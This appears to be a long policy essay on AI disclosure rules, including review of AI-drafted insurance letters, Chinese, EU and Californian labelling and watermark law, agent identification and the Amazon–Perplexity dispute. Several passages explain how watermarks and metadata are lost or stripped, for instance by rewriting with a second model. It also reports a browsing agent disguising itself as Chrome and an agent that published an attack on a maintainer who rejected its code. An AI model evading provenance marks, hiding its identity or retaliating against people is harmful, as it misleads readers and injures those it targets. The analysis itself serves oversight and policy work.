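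Figures from medicine suggest that this workload is unrealistic for careful review but close to how people already work. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care doctors typically process about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half, or 36 seconds each. Many probably need only a glance, but replying to a patient takes much longer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7% of the total, a reply took about 285 seconds without a draft and 265 with one. At 265 seconds each, a person could handle 108 replies in eight hours, and 200 would take nearly 15 hours.

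A simple formula gives the number of faulty letters that reach claimants each day:

faulty letters sent = N × p × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of drafts, p is the share that contain an error, and c is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer catches. If 5% of 200 daily drafts contain errors and the reviewer catches a third of those, as the doctors in the simulated inbox did on average, about 6.7 faulty letters go out each day. If the reviewer catches 90%, one faulty letter goes out each day.

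Better drafts also help. If 1% of drafts contained errors, even the weaker reviewer would let through only 1.3 faulty drafts a day. But people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so c may fall as AI improves. A handler who has approved 500 correct letters in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one. The systematic review mentions one such rare fault. In a simulated test of replies to teenage patients and their families, GPT-4 disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases, which could still mean one or two messages a day for a reviewer with 200 drafts.

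The insurer could review fewer letters and check each one properly. If a full check takes ten minutes, a handler can complete 40 in six hours and 40 minutes. The other 160 letters, such as acknowledgements and requests for photographs, could go out with a notice that AI wrote them and nobody checked them. This would be more honest than approving all 200 after 144 seconds each, and recipients would know which letters to read with more suspicion.

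### Whether checking restores accuracy and responsibility

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error when the material they check against is incomplete. A handler who compares the letter with a summary that omits the claimant's photographs will find no mistake, and has to read the original email to catch the omission. Reviewing a conclusion properly can take almost as long as reaching it, so a company that expects large savings from AI drafts should worry about how its staff are reviewing them.

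A second AI system might catch more of these omissions than a tired handler, and an insurer would be sensible to use one. But its check would not count as human review under the EU's guidelines for published text. This requirement makes more sense as a rule about responsibility, since software cannot be held responsible for a mistake. If accuracy were the only aim, the rule would be hard to defend, because it would favour a poor human check over a good automated one.

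Review gives a claimant someone to hold responsible, but a handler with 69 seconds to check a sum can be blamed for an error they had no fair chance to correct. Tobey and colleagues describe another Californian bill, AB 2575, that addresses a similar problem in health care. It would protect workers' choice to override clinical software and stop developers and deployers from using those choices as a defence in lawsuits over the software's output. Insurers should likewise remain responsible for reviews when the workload they set makes it impossible to review claims properly.

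### What the recipient still loses

If the handler checked everything and the sum is right, whether the claimant still loses anything depends on the kind of message. Most of the value of a payout letter is in the decision, so a careful check answers most of the objection. A letter of condolence is different because the reader values the writer's effort, which fact-checking can't replace.

Some duty to disclose may remain even for the payout, because recipients often know things the reviewer does not. The claimant knows the hall floor was two years old, and a patient knows she stopped taking a drug last month. A notice that AI prepared the letter might prompt them to look for errors that no member of staff could have found. The notice would be more useful if it listed the facts to check, for instance by asking the claimant to confirm the age of the floor.

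This also helps explain why SB 574 treats courts differently from patients. Judges and opposing lawyers have the training and databases to check citations, and doing so is their job. If they know AI was used, they can focus on the places where errors are most likely. Most patients cannot check whether a dose is right, so a review by a second clinician would help them more than a disclaimer. By this reasoning, the case for disclosure is stronger when a claims letter goes to an adviser or ombudsman than when only the claimant reads it.

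### Evidence that a review took place

A company that relies on a review exception should be able to show that the review happened. For published text, the European Commission accepts existing professional standards and adherence to an approved code of practice as evidence. This suits a newspaper with an established editing process better than an insurer that started publishing articles last year.

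A log of approvals and review times is weak evidence that a handler reviewed a letter, and edits show only that the handler read some of it, perhaps just the greeting. Better records would show which documents the handler opened before approving, which version of the letter the handler saw, and whether that version was the one sent. A short required entry, such as the number of the policy clause that supports the deduction, would be harder to complete without checking the policy. It would also take time, and handlers might start copying the number from the agent's draft.

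The insurer could learn more by planting known errors in a small share of drafts and counting how many the handlers catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If they caught 45 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The system must hold back every draft with a planted error, or a claimant might receive a false letter. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, since a handler who catches misspelled names may still miss omitted photographs.

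Another method is to have a second handler recalculate a random sample of claims from the original documents, without seeing the agent's figure or the first handler's decision. This takes more work per letter but can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. Both methods measure how well the whole team reviews, but neither can prove that a person checked a particular claimant's letter.

### Whether exceptions reward careful checking

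An exception for reviewed text gives companies an incentive to do only as much review as the regulator will accept. Suppose a careful ten-minute check costs an insurer 5 euros in wages, a 12-second approval costs 10 cents, and an AI notice costs 1 euro per letter in complaints and lost goodwill. If nobody inspects the reviews, the quick approval is the cheapest option. The insurer would prefer to give notice only if the expected penalty for a sham review exceeded 90 cents per letter. If regulators detected one sham review in 1,000, the penalty for each one detected would have to exceed 900 euros.

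Stricter enforcement would not make this insurer check more carefully, since at these prices it would switch to notices. The exception by itself encourages careful checking only where disclosure costs more than the check. A bank that expects to lose many customers by mentioning AI might pay for real reviews, but a clinic whose patients hardly mind the disclaimer has little reason to. This limit weakens the claim that review exceptions improve accuracy, though an honest notice is still better than a false impression of care.

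Other incentives may be more important. Doctors can lose a malpractice case, and lawyers can lose a client or face sanctions. The insurer has good reason to catch an offer that is 1,000 euros too high but much less reason to catch one that is 1,000 euros too low, so its reviewers may check carefully only for offers that are too high.

Under SB 574, lawyers must disclose whether or not they review the work, so they have no incentive to fake a review to avoid disclosure. But a real review doesn't exempt them either, so SB 574 relies on sanctions and professional discipline to make them check. A middle course would be to waive the AI notice only if the letter names the reviewer and describes the check, for example "Maria Novak compared this amount with your policy and your photographs". A careful insurer could print that sentence at almost no extra cost. An insurer that printed it after a 12-second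 approval would be making a false statement to a customer, which is easier to prove and punish than an inadequate review.

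## Labels and hidden marks after the content is sent or published

Suppose the insurer ends its claims letter with a line saying that AI drafted it. The claimant copies only the two paragraphs about worn flooring into an email to the adviser. The adviser now has AI text without a disclosure, although nobody has broken a rule or tried to hide anything. Because a disclosure that reaches the first reader may not reach any later ones, lawmakers have to decide how long it must last and who must preserve it.

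China, the EU and California combine visible labels with hidden marks. Anyone can crop or delete a visible label, and some hidden marks don't carry over to a screenshot.

### China's labels from generation to publication

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have applied since 1 September 2025. They divide the labeling work among the service that generates content, the user who publishes it and the platform that carries it. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the technical details. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives these details in English.

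Suppose an employee of a Chinese insurer asks a public AI service for an article about burst pipes and a matching picture, then posts both on a social network. The service must first add an explicit label if its output could confuse or mislead the public. This condition is broad, because the standard's examples include writing tools that imitate people, image generators and music generators. The article can carry the words "AI generated" or a small raised "AI" at its beginning, middle or end. The lettering on the picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 50 pixels if that side is 1,000 pixels long. Audio can use the rhythm short-long-short-short, Morse code for "AI", instead of words.

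The service must also add an implicit label to the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the file). The label identifies the content as AI-generated, names the service that made it and gives a reference number. The Measures encourage but don't require watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content itself. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads the responsible bureau at China's internet regulator, explained that many small platforms lack the technical ability to handle watermarks.

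When the employee posts the article and picture, the employee must declare that they are AI-generated and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform checks the metadata and puts a notice next to the post. The wording depends on the evidence:

| What the platform has | What the notice tells readers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
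| No such metadata, but the user declares AI | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

The platform then adds its own name and reference number to the metadata. If someone moves the picture to a second platform, that platform's details replace the first one's. An investigator can therefore find the service that made the picture and the last platform that carried it, but not any platforms in between. Yu defends this as a way to keep platforms' costs down.

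Labelling is least reliable for plain text. A chat service can meet the visible label requirement with a permanent notice next to the text in its window. Files that users download or export must contain the label, but a paragraph that the employee copies from the window and pastes elsewhere may have neither a label nor metadata. Disclosure then depends on the employee's declaration.

### Private email and internal business use

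The Measures do not require someone who sends a private email to declare that AI wrote it. Users must declare AI content when they use an online service to "publish" it, and platforms must put notices around published content. In the translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025), these notices are meant to remind "the public". A letter to one claimant is not published, so neither the handler nor the email provider has these duties.

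The service that generated the text still has to label it, because the provider cannot know whether the user will post or email it. If the handler writes the letter with a public AI app and exports it as a file, the file should carry both labels.

Purely internal tools are outside the rules. The Measures apply to online information services that three earlier regulations cover, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers generation services "to the public", including through a programming interface. An agent that an insurer builds for its own staff is therefore not covered, but the same agent is covered if the insurer puts it in its customer app. If the insurer rents a model through a public programming interface, the model's maker is a provider and may have to label the model's output, even if only staff use the agent.

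### Output without a visible label

Users can ask a Chinese service for content without the explicit label, for example because a designer doesn't want lettering across an illustration. The service can refuse. If it agrees, it must first make the user's labelling duties clear in the user agreement, and it must keep logs for at least six months. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes that the implicit label stays in the file.

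This moves the duty to label from the service to the user instead of ending it. Regulators can use the log to find out who received the unlabelled version, but only while the service keeps the log. If a fake photograph of flood damage surfaces after seven months and someone has stripped its metadata, the service may no longer have a record of who asked for it.

Some companies sell this option. OCPL reports that Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video generator, labels free users' output but lets paying users omit the visible label. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which serves customers abroad, leaves the label off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

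The Measures also forbid anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to supply tools for doing so, whether or not the content has been published. They don't define malice. An employee who loses the label by cropping a picture to fit a page probably isn't acting maliciously, but one who removes it to pass the picture off as a photograph of real damage doesn't have that excuse.

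### Enforcement in China

According to official figures given by Yu, the main generating services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and the main platforms added notices to more than 220 million. That is about one notice for every 680 labelled items, but this ratio is a poor measure of compliance because people never publish most of what they generate. In a survey by the secretariat of China's cybersecurity standards committee, 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels a month after the rules began, and 60% thought the labels helped them.

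OCPL's study, written after nearly ten months, is less favourable. It found many clearly AI-made videos still without labels on WeChat and Rednote in early June 2026, after several enforcement campaigns. One campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, not all of it AI-made, while Rednote alone receives more than nine million posts a day. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove labels, and free tools on GitHub also remove them.

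Users of Rednote and Weibo also complain that the platforms flag posts they wrote themselves as AI-generated, and some digital artists livestream their work to prove that they made it. These mistakes make evasion tools attractive even to people who didn't use AI.

Sources disagree on whether platforms must search for unlabelled AI content. OCPL writes that they must actively detect it, while Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory. The text of the Measures supports Yu. A platform must check the metadata, and must add a notice if it detects other traces of AI, but the Measures do not specify how thoroughly it must look. OCPL also notes that no binding standard sets how accurate detection must be. A platform that looks less carefully will find less to label, and regulators will struggle to prove that it broke the rule.

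### The EU's hidden marks and the December deadline

The EU puts more of the burden on the companies that make AI systems. The marking duty in Article 50(2) has covered new generative systems since 2 August 2026 and older ones since the grace period ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The European Commission does not require anyone to go back and mark output generated before 2 August. Much unmarked AI text will therefore stay in circulation, so a missing mark will not show that a person wrote the text.

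The details are in a voluntary code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) published in June. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged it adequate, so a company can use it to demonstrate compliance. GeekWire reports that about 190 organisations signed the code but only 82 signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

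For most content, signatories must use two hidden marks: signed metadata and a watermark. A PDF of the claims letter can carry both. Text typed into an email or a chat window can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone, and requires one only above 200 tokens (about 150 words). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports Bontcheva's explanation that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts.

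The threshold matters for business email. The agent's earlier draft about worn flooring refuses part of a claim, but because it has only 29 words, it could leave a signatory's system with no hidden mark if sent as the text of an email. A two-page marketing email would carry one.

Under the code, signatories' systems should also keep the metadata of any file a user feeds into them, as far as technically feasible. Their terms of use must forbid customers from intentionally removing metadata marks. Signatories must also provide a detector, normally free of charge, and if they retire it, they must replace it with one that still recognises old marks. If a signatory closes down and nobody takes over a detector it developed itself, it must give the detector to the authorities.

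### Each new reader's first exposure

Article 50(5) requires disclosure by the time each person is first exposed to the content. If the insurer publishes an unreviewed AI article about flood risk, a reader who finds it next year is entitled to the same label as the first visitor.

The insurer cannot control every copy, so the Commission asks deployers for proportionate measures, such as contracts that require distribution partners to display the label. If a local news site takes the article under such a contract and drops the label, the insurer can cite the contract. If another site copies the article without permission, the insurer probably has no further duty under Article 50. The site probably has none either, because it did not use the AI system. The Commission only encourages such sites to inform their readers. Very large platforms have more reason to act, because the EU's Digital Services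 Act already requires them to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and marks help them find AI content.

For hidden marks, the Commission treats first exposure as the moment when a person wants to verify the content and opens the detector, so someone who never becomes suspicious never reaches it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The criticism is fair if hidden marks are supposed to inform readers directly, but they make more sense as evidence for platforms, journalists and investigators, who can then inform everyone else.

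### California's duties for platforms

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not apply to the claims letter. It would matter if the claimant supported the claim with an AI-made photograph of a ruined floor. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that the act applies to makers of publicly available generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to embed a hidden ("latent") disclosure containing the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a tool that detects this disclosure and let users add a visible label. Two weeks after these requirements took effect, Gonzalez reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection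 tools* (2026) that some of the detection tools were missing.

From 1 January 2027, an amending law, AB 853, extends the duties to social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must check content for embedded data about its origin, tell users when that data reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. Unlike Chinese platforms, they don't have to add a notice when they merely suspect AI. This spares human artists from having their work wrongly labelled, but people can avoid the notice by stripping the data before they upload a picture.

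From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures. From 2028, new cameras and phones must be able to mark what they record. An insurer could then ask for a photograph with a camera's mark instead of trying to prove that an unmarked one came from AI. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a platform that ignored the rule for 30 days could owe $150,000.

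### How metadata and text watermarks work

To add signed metadata, the AI company's software attaches a record that AI made the file, includes a hash (a short string calculated from the file's contents), and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and whether the contents have changed. The usual format is C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, says C2PA is the only technology that currently meets the code's description. OpenAI has attached C2PA data to images since 2024.

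A digital signature shows tampering with the record attached to a file, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing that record. A screenshot creates a new file without it. Converting or re-saving a file can also remove the record, and people do both every day without meaning to hide anything.

A text watermark is part of the choice of words, so there is no separate note to lose. A language model often has several equally good words to choose from, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarked model instead picks using a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they follow the pattern it produces. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind.

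A simplified version shows how the check works. Suppose the key gives each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, depending on the words before it, and the model prefers a 1 when it has a free choice. About half the words in unmarked text will score 1. Marked text might reach 60%, since many words leave no choice. For a text of n words in which a share s score 1, the detector calculates:

z = 2√n × (s − 0.5)

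With 400 words and a share of 60%, z is 4, and only about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high. With 25 words and the same share, z is 1, which about one in six unmarked texts would reach. Real watermarks combine many such scores, but they still need enough text, which is why the EU code sets a minimum length. They also need text that can be written in more than one way. A sum, a policy number or a line of program code usually has one correct form, so changing it to add a watermark would make it wrong.

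### What copying, editing and a second model do

Suppose the insurer sends a long letter as a PDF with signed metadata, a watermark and a visible line about AI at the end.

| What happens next | Signed metadata | Text watermark | Visible line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant forwards the PDF | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| The claimant copies most of the text into an email | Lost | Stays | Lost unless copied |
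| The claimant sends a screenshot of the page | Lost | Stays in the wording | Stays if in the picture |
| Someone edits a few sentences and saves a new file | May be lost | Weaker | Usually stays |
| A second AI model rewrites everything | Usually lost | Lost | May be lost |

A text watermark survives a screenshot better than one might expect, because the image preserves the words in their original order. An investigator can convert the image back into text and run the detector.

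Editing weakens a watermark gradually. Each word's score depends on the words before it, so replacing one word also disturbs the scores of the next few. If edits leave only half of the pattern in the 400-word text, the share falls from 60% to 55% and z falls from 4 to 2. Roughly 2% of unmarked texts would score that high, so a regulator who flagged every text with a z of 2 or more would wrongly flag about 230 of 10,000 letters written by people. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but miss the edited text.

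Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it, but gives no detection rates for either. The machine-learning researcher Raschka notes that a second model without a watermark can do the rewriting, though the text may get worse because the model works without information about which words carry the pattern. If the second model adds its own watermark, the new text can still be detected as AI-made, but only with the detector from that model's company. ComplianceHub reports that signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which should reduce this problem.

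When no mark remains, platforms have to guess from the content whether AI was involved, and image detectors have been unreliable at this in recent tests. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. Detectors trained on one model's images lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models.

### Marks on human work, and missing marks on AI work

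A watermark shows where AI chose the words, which does not quite match what the law requires to be marked. The EU exempts translations from marking, but translations by Anthropic's model, Claude, carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to translate or clean up their own press releases could give them an AI signature. Simple proofreading carries little risk because a few corrected commas leave too little to detect. A claims letter that a person wrote carefully could therefore be flagged once it is translated, even though the agent's 29-word refusal is too short to be flagged.

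Marks can also be missing for technical reasons. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. The insurer would have to know its agent's model and settings before relying on the mark.

Few recipients can check text for the watermark in any case. Anyone can test a file for Anthropic's signed metadata, but its text detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, as well as some business customers. The EU code allows this restriction because a weak result could mislead people who don't know how to interpret it. The claimant's adviser would probably have to find a journalist or researcher to run the test. A positive result would suggest that Claude was involved at some point, but wouldn't show whether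 it wrote the letter or heavily edited it. The watermark also contains nothing that identifies the sender.

Companies had little reason to adopt these marks voluntarily. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped plans for a text watermark in 2024, after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text. Under a common rule, companies need not fear losing those users to competitors that also follow it.

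### Who bears the risk when the mark is gone

In the EU, marks must be only as robust as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art, so a provider is not automatically in breach when a mark is lost. A watermark can meet this standard even if a complete rewrite removes it. But the European Commission expects marks to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, so a watermark that disappears when a customer corrects a few words may fall short. The provider must also improve its methods as the technology develops.

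If the insurer publishes an unreviewed AI article on flood risk, it has to label the article visibly, even if editing removed the watermark. But the claims letter needs no visible label in the EU, so once its hidden mark is gone, Article 50 gives the adviser no other way to learn that AI was involved. The adviser may wrongly assume that a handler made the judgement in the letter and spend an hour disputing it.

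China's rules leave readers with less of this risk when content is public. Even if the metadata is gone, users must declare that they used AI, and platforms must add a notice if they find traces of it. Some of the risk moves to human writers, who may have to prove that they did not use AI. Readers of private letters are in much the same position in China as in Europe.

The insurer can help the adviser more than any hidden mark could. It could put the AI disclosure next to the decision instead of at the end of the letter, so that anyone who copies the decision is likely to copy the disclosure too. The log of drafts and edits that an auditor would need could also help, because it stays the same when someone screenshots the letter, paraphrases it or runs it through a second model. The adviser can rely on this log only if the insurer keeps it for at least as long as the claimant can challenge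 the payout, and answers truthfully when someone with the claimant's permission asks how it produced the letter.

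## On whose behalf the agent acts, and what agents must tell other machines

A watermark can help show that AI wrote an email, but not who the AI was working for. If an insurer's agent asks a plumber to repair a burst pipe and says only that it is an AI, the plumber still doesn't know who will pay.

If a human go-between hires a plumber without revealing that there is a client, English and American law generally let the plumber hold the go-between to the contract. Software has no money and nobody can sue it, so a plumber who deals with an anonymous software agent may have no one to bill.

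The opposite also happens. A shop can know which customer's account an order came from without knowing that an AI agent placed it.

### Whether EU law requires the principal's name

In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to design agents that disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", so that people can see who delegated the task and who is accountable for the result.

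Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and does not mention a principal. The Commission's description of what a notice must contain, a few pages after the passage on agents, also covers only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party.

The best argument for the wider reading comes from the Act's recitals, which say the notice should help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust the system. A plumber can hardly judge a repair order without knowing who placed it. But courts normally use recitals to interpret the words of an article, and this Article doesn't mention principals. A court would probably hesitate to uphold a fine for failing to disclose one.

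Other laws sometimes require an agent to name whom it acts for. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive, commercial communications must make clear on whose behalf they are sent, so an agent's sales email must name the company whether or not Article 50 requires it. A repair order is not advertising, so the directive does not require the agent to tell the plumber whom it acts for.

A provider cannot know the principal when it builds the agent, but it can add a field that the user must fill in before the agent writes to anyone. Deciding what to put in the field may be harder. The insurer might outsource repairs to a claims company whose agent emails the plumber, and the guidelines do not specify whether that agent should name the claims company, the insurer or both. The plumber would mainly want to know who has agreed to pay.

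### Reporting back to the person who gave the instructions

Agents should also identify themselves to the people who instruct them, at key steps and at every new interaction. The European Commission includes steps where the agent received or relied on the output of another AI system. Disclosure is useful at those steps, though it seems unnecessary for a handler who has just given the agent a task.

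Suppose the insurer's agent asks a plumbing firm for a quote, and the firm's agent replies with 1,200 euros from a standard price list. If the insurer's agent reports, "The plumber estimates 1,200 euros", the handler may approve the repair believing that a plumber has considered the job. A better report would be "The firm's AI agent quoted 1,200 euros from a price list, and no plumber has seen the pipe". The handler might then ask for a visit before approving the repair.

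The guidelines do not clearly require an agent to disclose the other systems it relies on. Read literally, they require only that the agent disclose itself when it relies on another system. Even this is a "should", whereas agents "must" disclose themselves and their principal to the people they deal with. An insurer that wants to know where its agent's facts came from would be wise to require that in the agent's instructions.

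Even a well-instructed agent can report only the information it has. If the plumbing firm's agent signs its email "Tom", the insurer's agent may treat the quote as coming from a person.

### Messages meant only for machines

The firm's agent may not have to identify itself to another agent, because background calls need no interaction notice if their output is not intended to reach a person. The European Commission also exempts messages between agents from machine-readable marks, as long as people don't perceive the messages.

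The difference in wording matters when a message ends up somewhere unexpected. Suppose the insurer's agent sends the plumbing firm's scheduling agent this note:

> Hall floor was worn before the leak. Customer may dispute this. Keep work in the hall to a minimum.

The scheduling agent copies the note into a job sheet, and the plumber shows it to the homeowner. Nobody intended the plumber or the homeowner to read the note, so the insurer's agent probably owed no interaction notice. But both have now read it, so it no longer fits the exemption from marking. The insurer's agent would have had to add the mark when it wrote the note, before anyone could know who would see it.

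The plumber still has some protection. The scheduling agent deals with the plumber directly, so its provider must give the plumber an interaction notice and, on a generous reading of the guidelines, should also disclose that the note came from another AI. The homeowner sees only a sheet of paper and may reasonably think that a claims handler wrote the note.

Providers could avoid most of this by having agents label every message as sent by an AI, identify whom it was sent for, and keep that information attached when they pass the message on. This would take almost no effort, but the exclusions leave it voluntary.

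However, a provider cannot avoid the duty by dividing the work between agents. The guidelines cover an agent that works through other agents if those other agents talk to people. If one agent decides what to offer the homeowner and another makes the offer by phone, the first is not exempt merely because it never speaks to anyone.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

When an agent visits a website, it mostly sends web requests, which the Commission also exempts from marking. A website that wants agents to identify themselves must therefore rely on another rule. In the United States, Amazon first tried to use the law against hacking.

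Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a short text naming the software. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the assistant. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser".

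According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Comet's assistant worked inside customers' accounts, so Amazon knew who the customer was, but said it could not tell the assistant's activity from the customer's.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which a federal appeals court overturned on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. On the facts before the court, the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers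 criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" under the hacking laws and did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. It noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court let the ruling stand (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, which Amazon says also does not identify itself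 while browsing.

Perplexity had a practical reason not to identify its assistant, because an honest user-agent string would have let Amazon block it automatically. A notice to a person rarely has such an immediate effect. Perplexity says the dispute is about customers' freedom, and CX Dive quotes its complaint that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

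Amazon has the better case on identification, because a shop has legitimate reasons to know when software is using an account, such as spotting fraud. But Amazon also sells its own AI agents and complains that outside ones bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so it has commercial reasons to keep competitors out. Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves and also limit when a dominant shop may turn them away. Without that limit, agents that identify themselves would risk losing access to the shops their users want most.

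### An agent with no clear owner

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, had the opposite problem from Amazon. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that after he rejected a code change from an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun", the agent researched his background and published an article attacking his character.

Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI, but not who was running it. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the agent had posted an apology but seemed to be carrying on across other projects, and that it was unclear whether its owner was paying attention. A follow-up in The Decoder, *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, reported that the agent was still active at the time and nobody had claimed responsibility.

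Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI agent, so an AI label would have given him no new information. He needed to reach someone who could stop the agent and answer for the article, but a name like "MJ Rathbun" identifies only the agent.

The EU's rules might not have helped much. Willison identified the agent as running on OpenClaw. The European Commission says that releasing an AI system under an open-source licence does not exempt it from Article 50, although those who make only components are exempt. But someone who runs open-source software on their own computer can delete any disclosure built into it, including a delegation notice, and people who expect complaints have the most reason to do so. A hobbyist acting purely privately also has no duties as a deployer under the Act.

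### How an agent could prove who it is

A false delegation notice can do more harm than no notice. If a fraudster emails a plumber claiming to be the insurer's agent, the plumber may send back bank details. User-agent strings can also be faked, since any software can send any text.

Signed web requests make impersonation harder. The agent's provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to sign parts of the request, such as the web address and the time. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the signature covers an expiry time, someone who copies the request can reuse it only until that time. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, published a general method for such signatures in 2024.

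A valid signature shows whose key signed the request, often the provider's, but doesn't necessarily identify the customer or show what the customer authorised. An agent posing as a person can also leave its requests unsigned, so signatures are more useful for preventing impersonation of honest agents than for detecting dishonest ones.

The EU's digital identity wallets and its proposed business wallets could supply more of the missing information. According to the European Commission, they can hold electronic attestations of an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations. The insurer's agent could show the plumber an attestation that it may order repairs up to 1,500 euros until the end of June. If it ordered work costing 4,000 euros, the plumber would know to call the insurer before starting. Providers do not have to offer verifiable credentials, because the Commission presents them as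 an example of good notice, to be used as far as feasible.

Researchers have made similar proposals. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information for people who deal with that instance. After an incident, an investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to contact. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the protocols people use to log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry separate credentials for the user, for itself and for the permission linking them.

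All these methods rely on whoever issues the credentials. A careless issuer could give a fraudster's agent a valid attestation in the insurer's name. Even a correct attestation does not show that the agent understood its instructions.

### China's plans for registering agents

China has begun planning a national identity system for AI agents. On 8 May 2026 the internet regulator and two other central government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The Opinions propose exploring registration platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities. Others could search for an agent and see its developer, how it is deployed, its interface protocols and its compliance certificates.

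This list does not include the principal. A plumber who looked up the insurer's agent could learn which company developed it, but not necessarily which customer it was working for. The Opinions also call for users to keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The right to know resembles the EU's reporting back, and belongs to the agent's user, not to the people the agent contacts.

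The identity plans do not bind companies. The Opinions describe them with verbs such as "explore" and "study", and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes the document as a measure to carry out the government's "AI+" initiative. Binding requirements may follow, since the Opinions support mandatory standards in areas such as healthcare and transport and set out plans for filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. For office work and other lower-risk uses, they rely mainly on self-assessment, platform governance and industry self-regulation.

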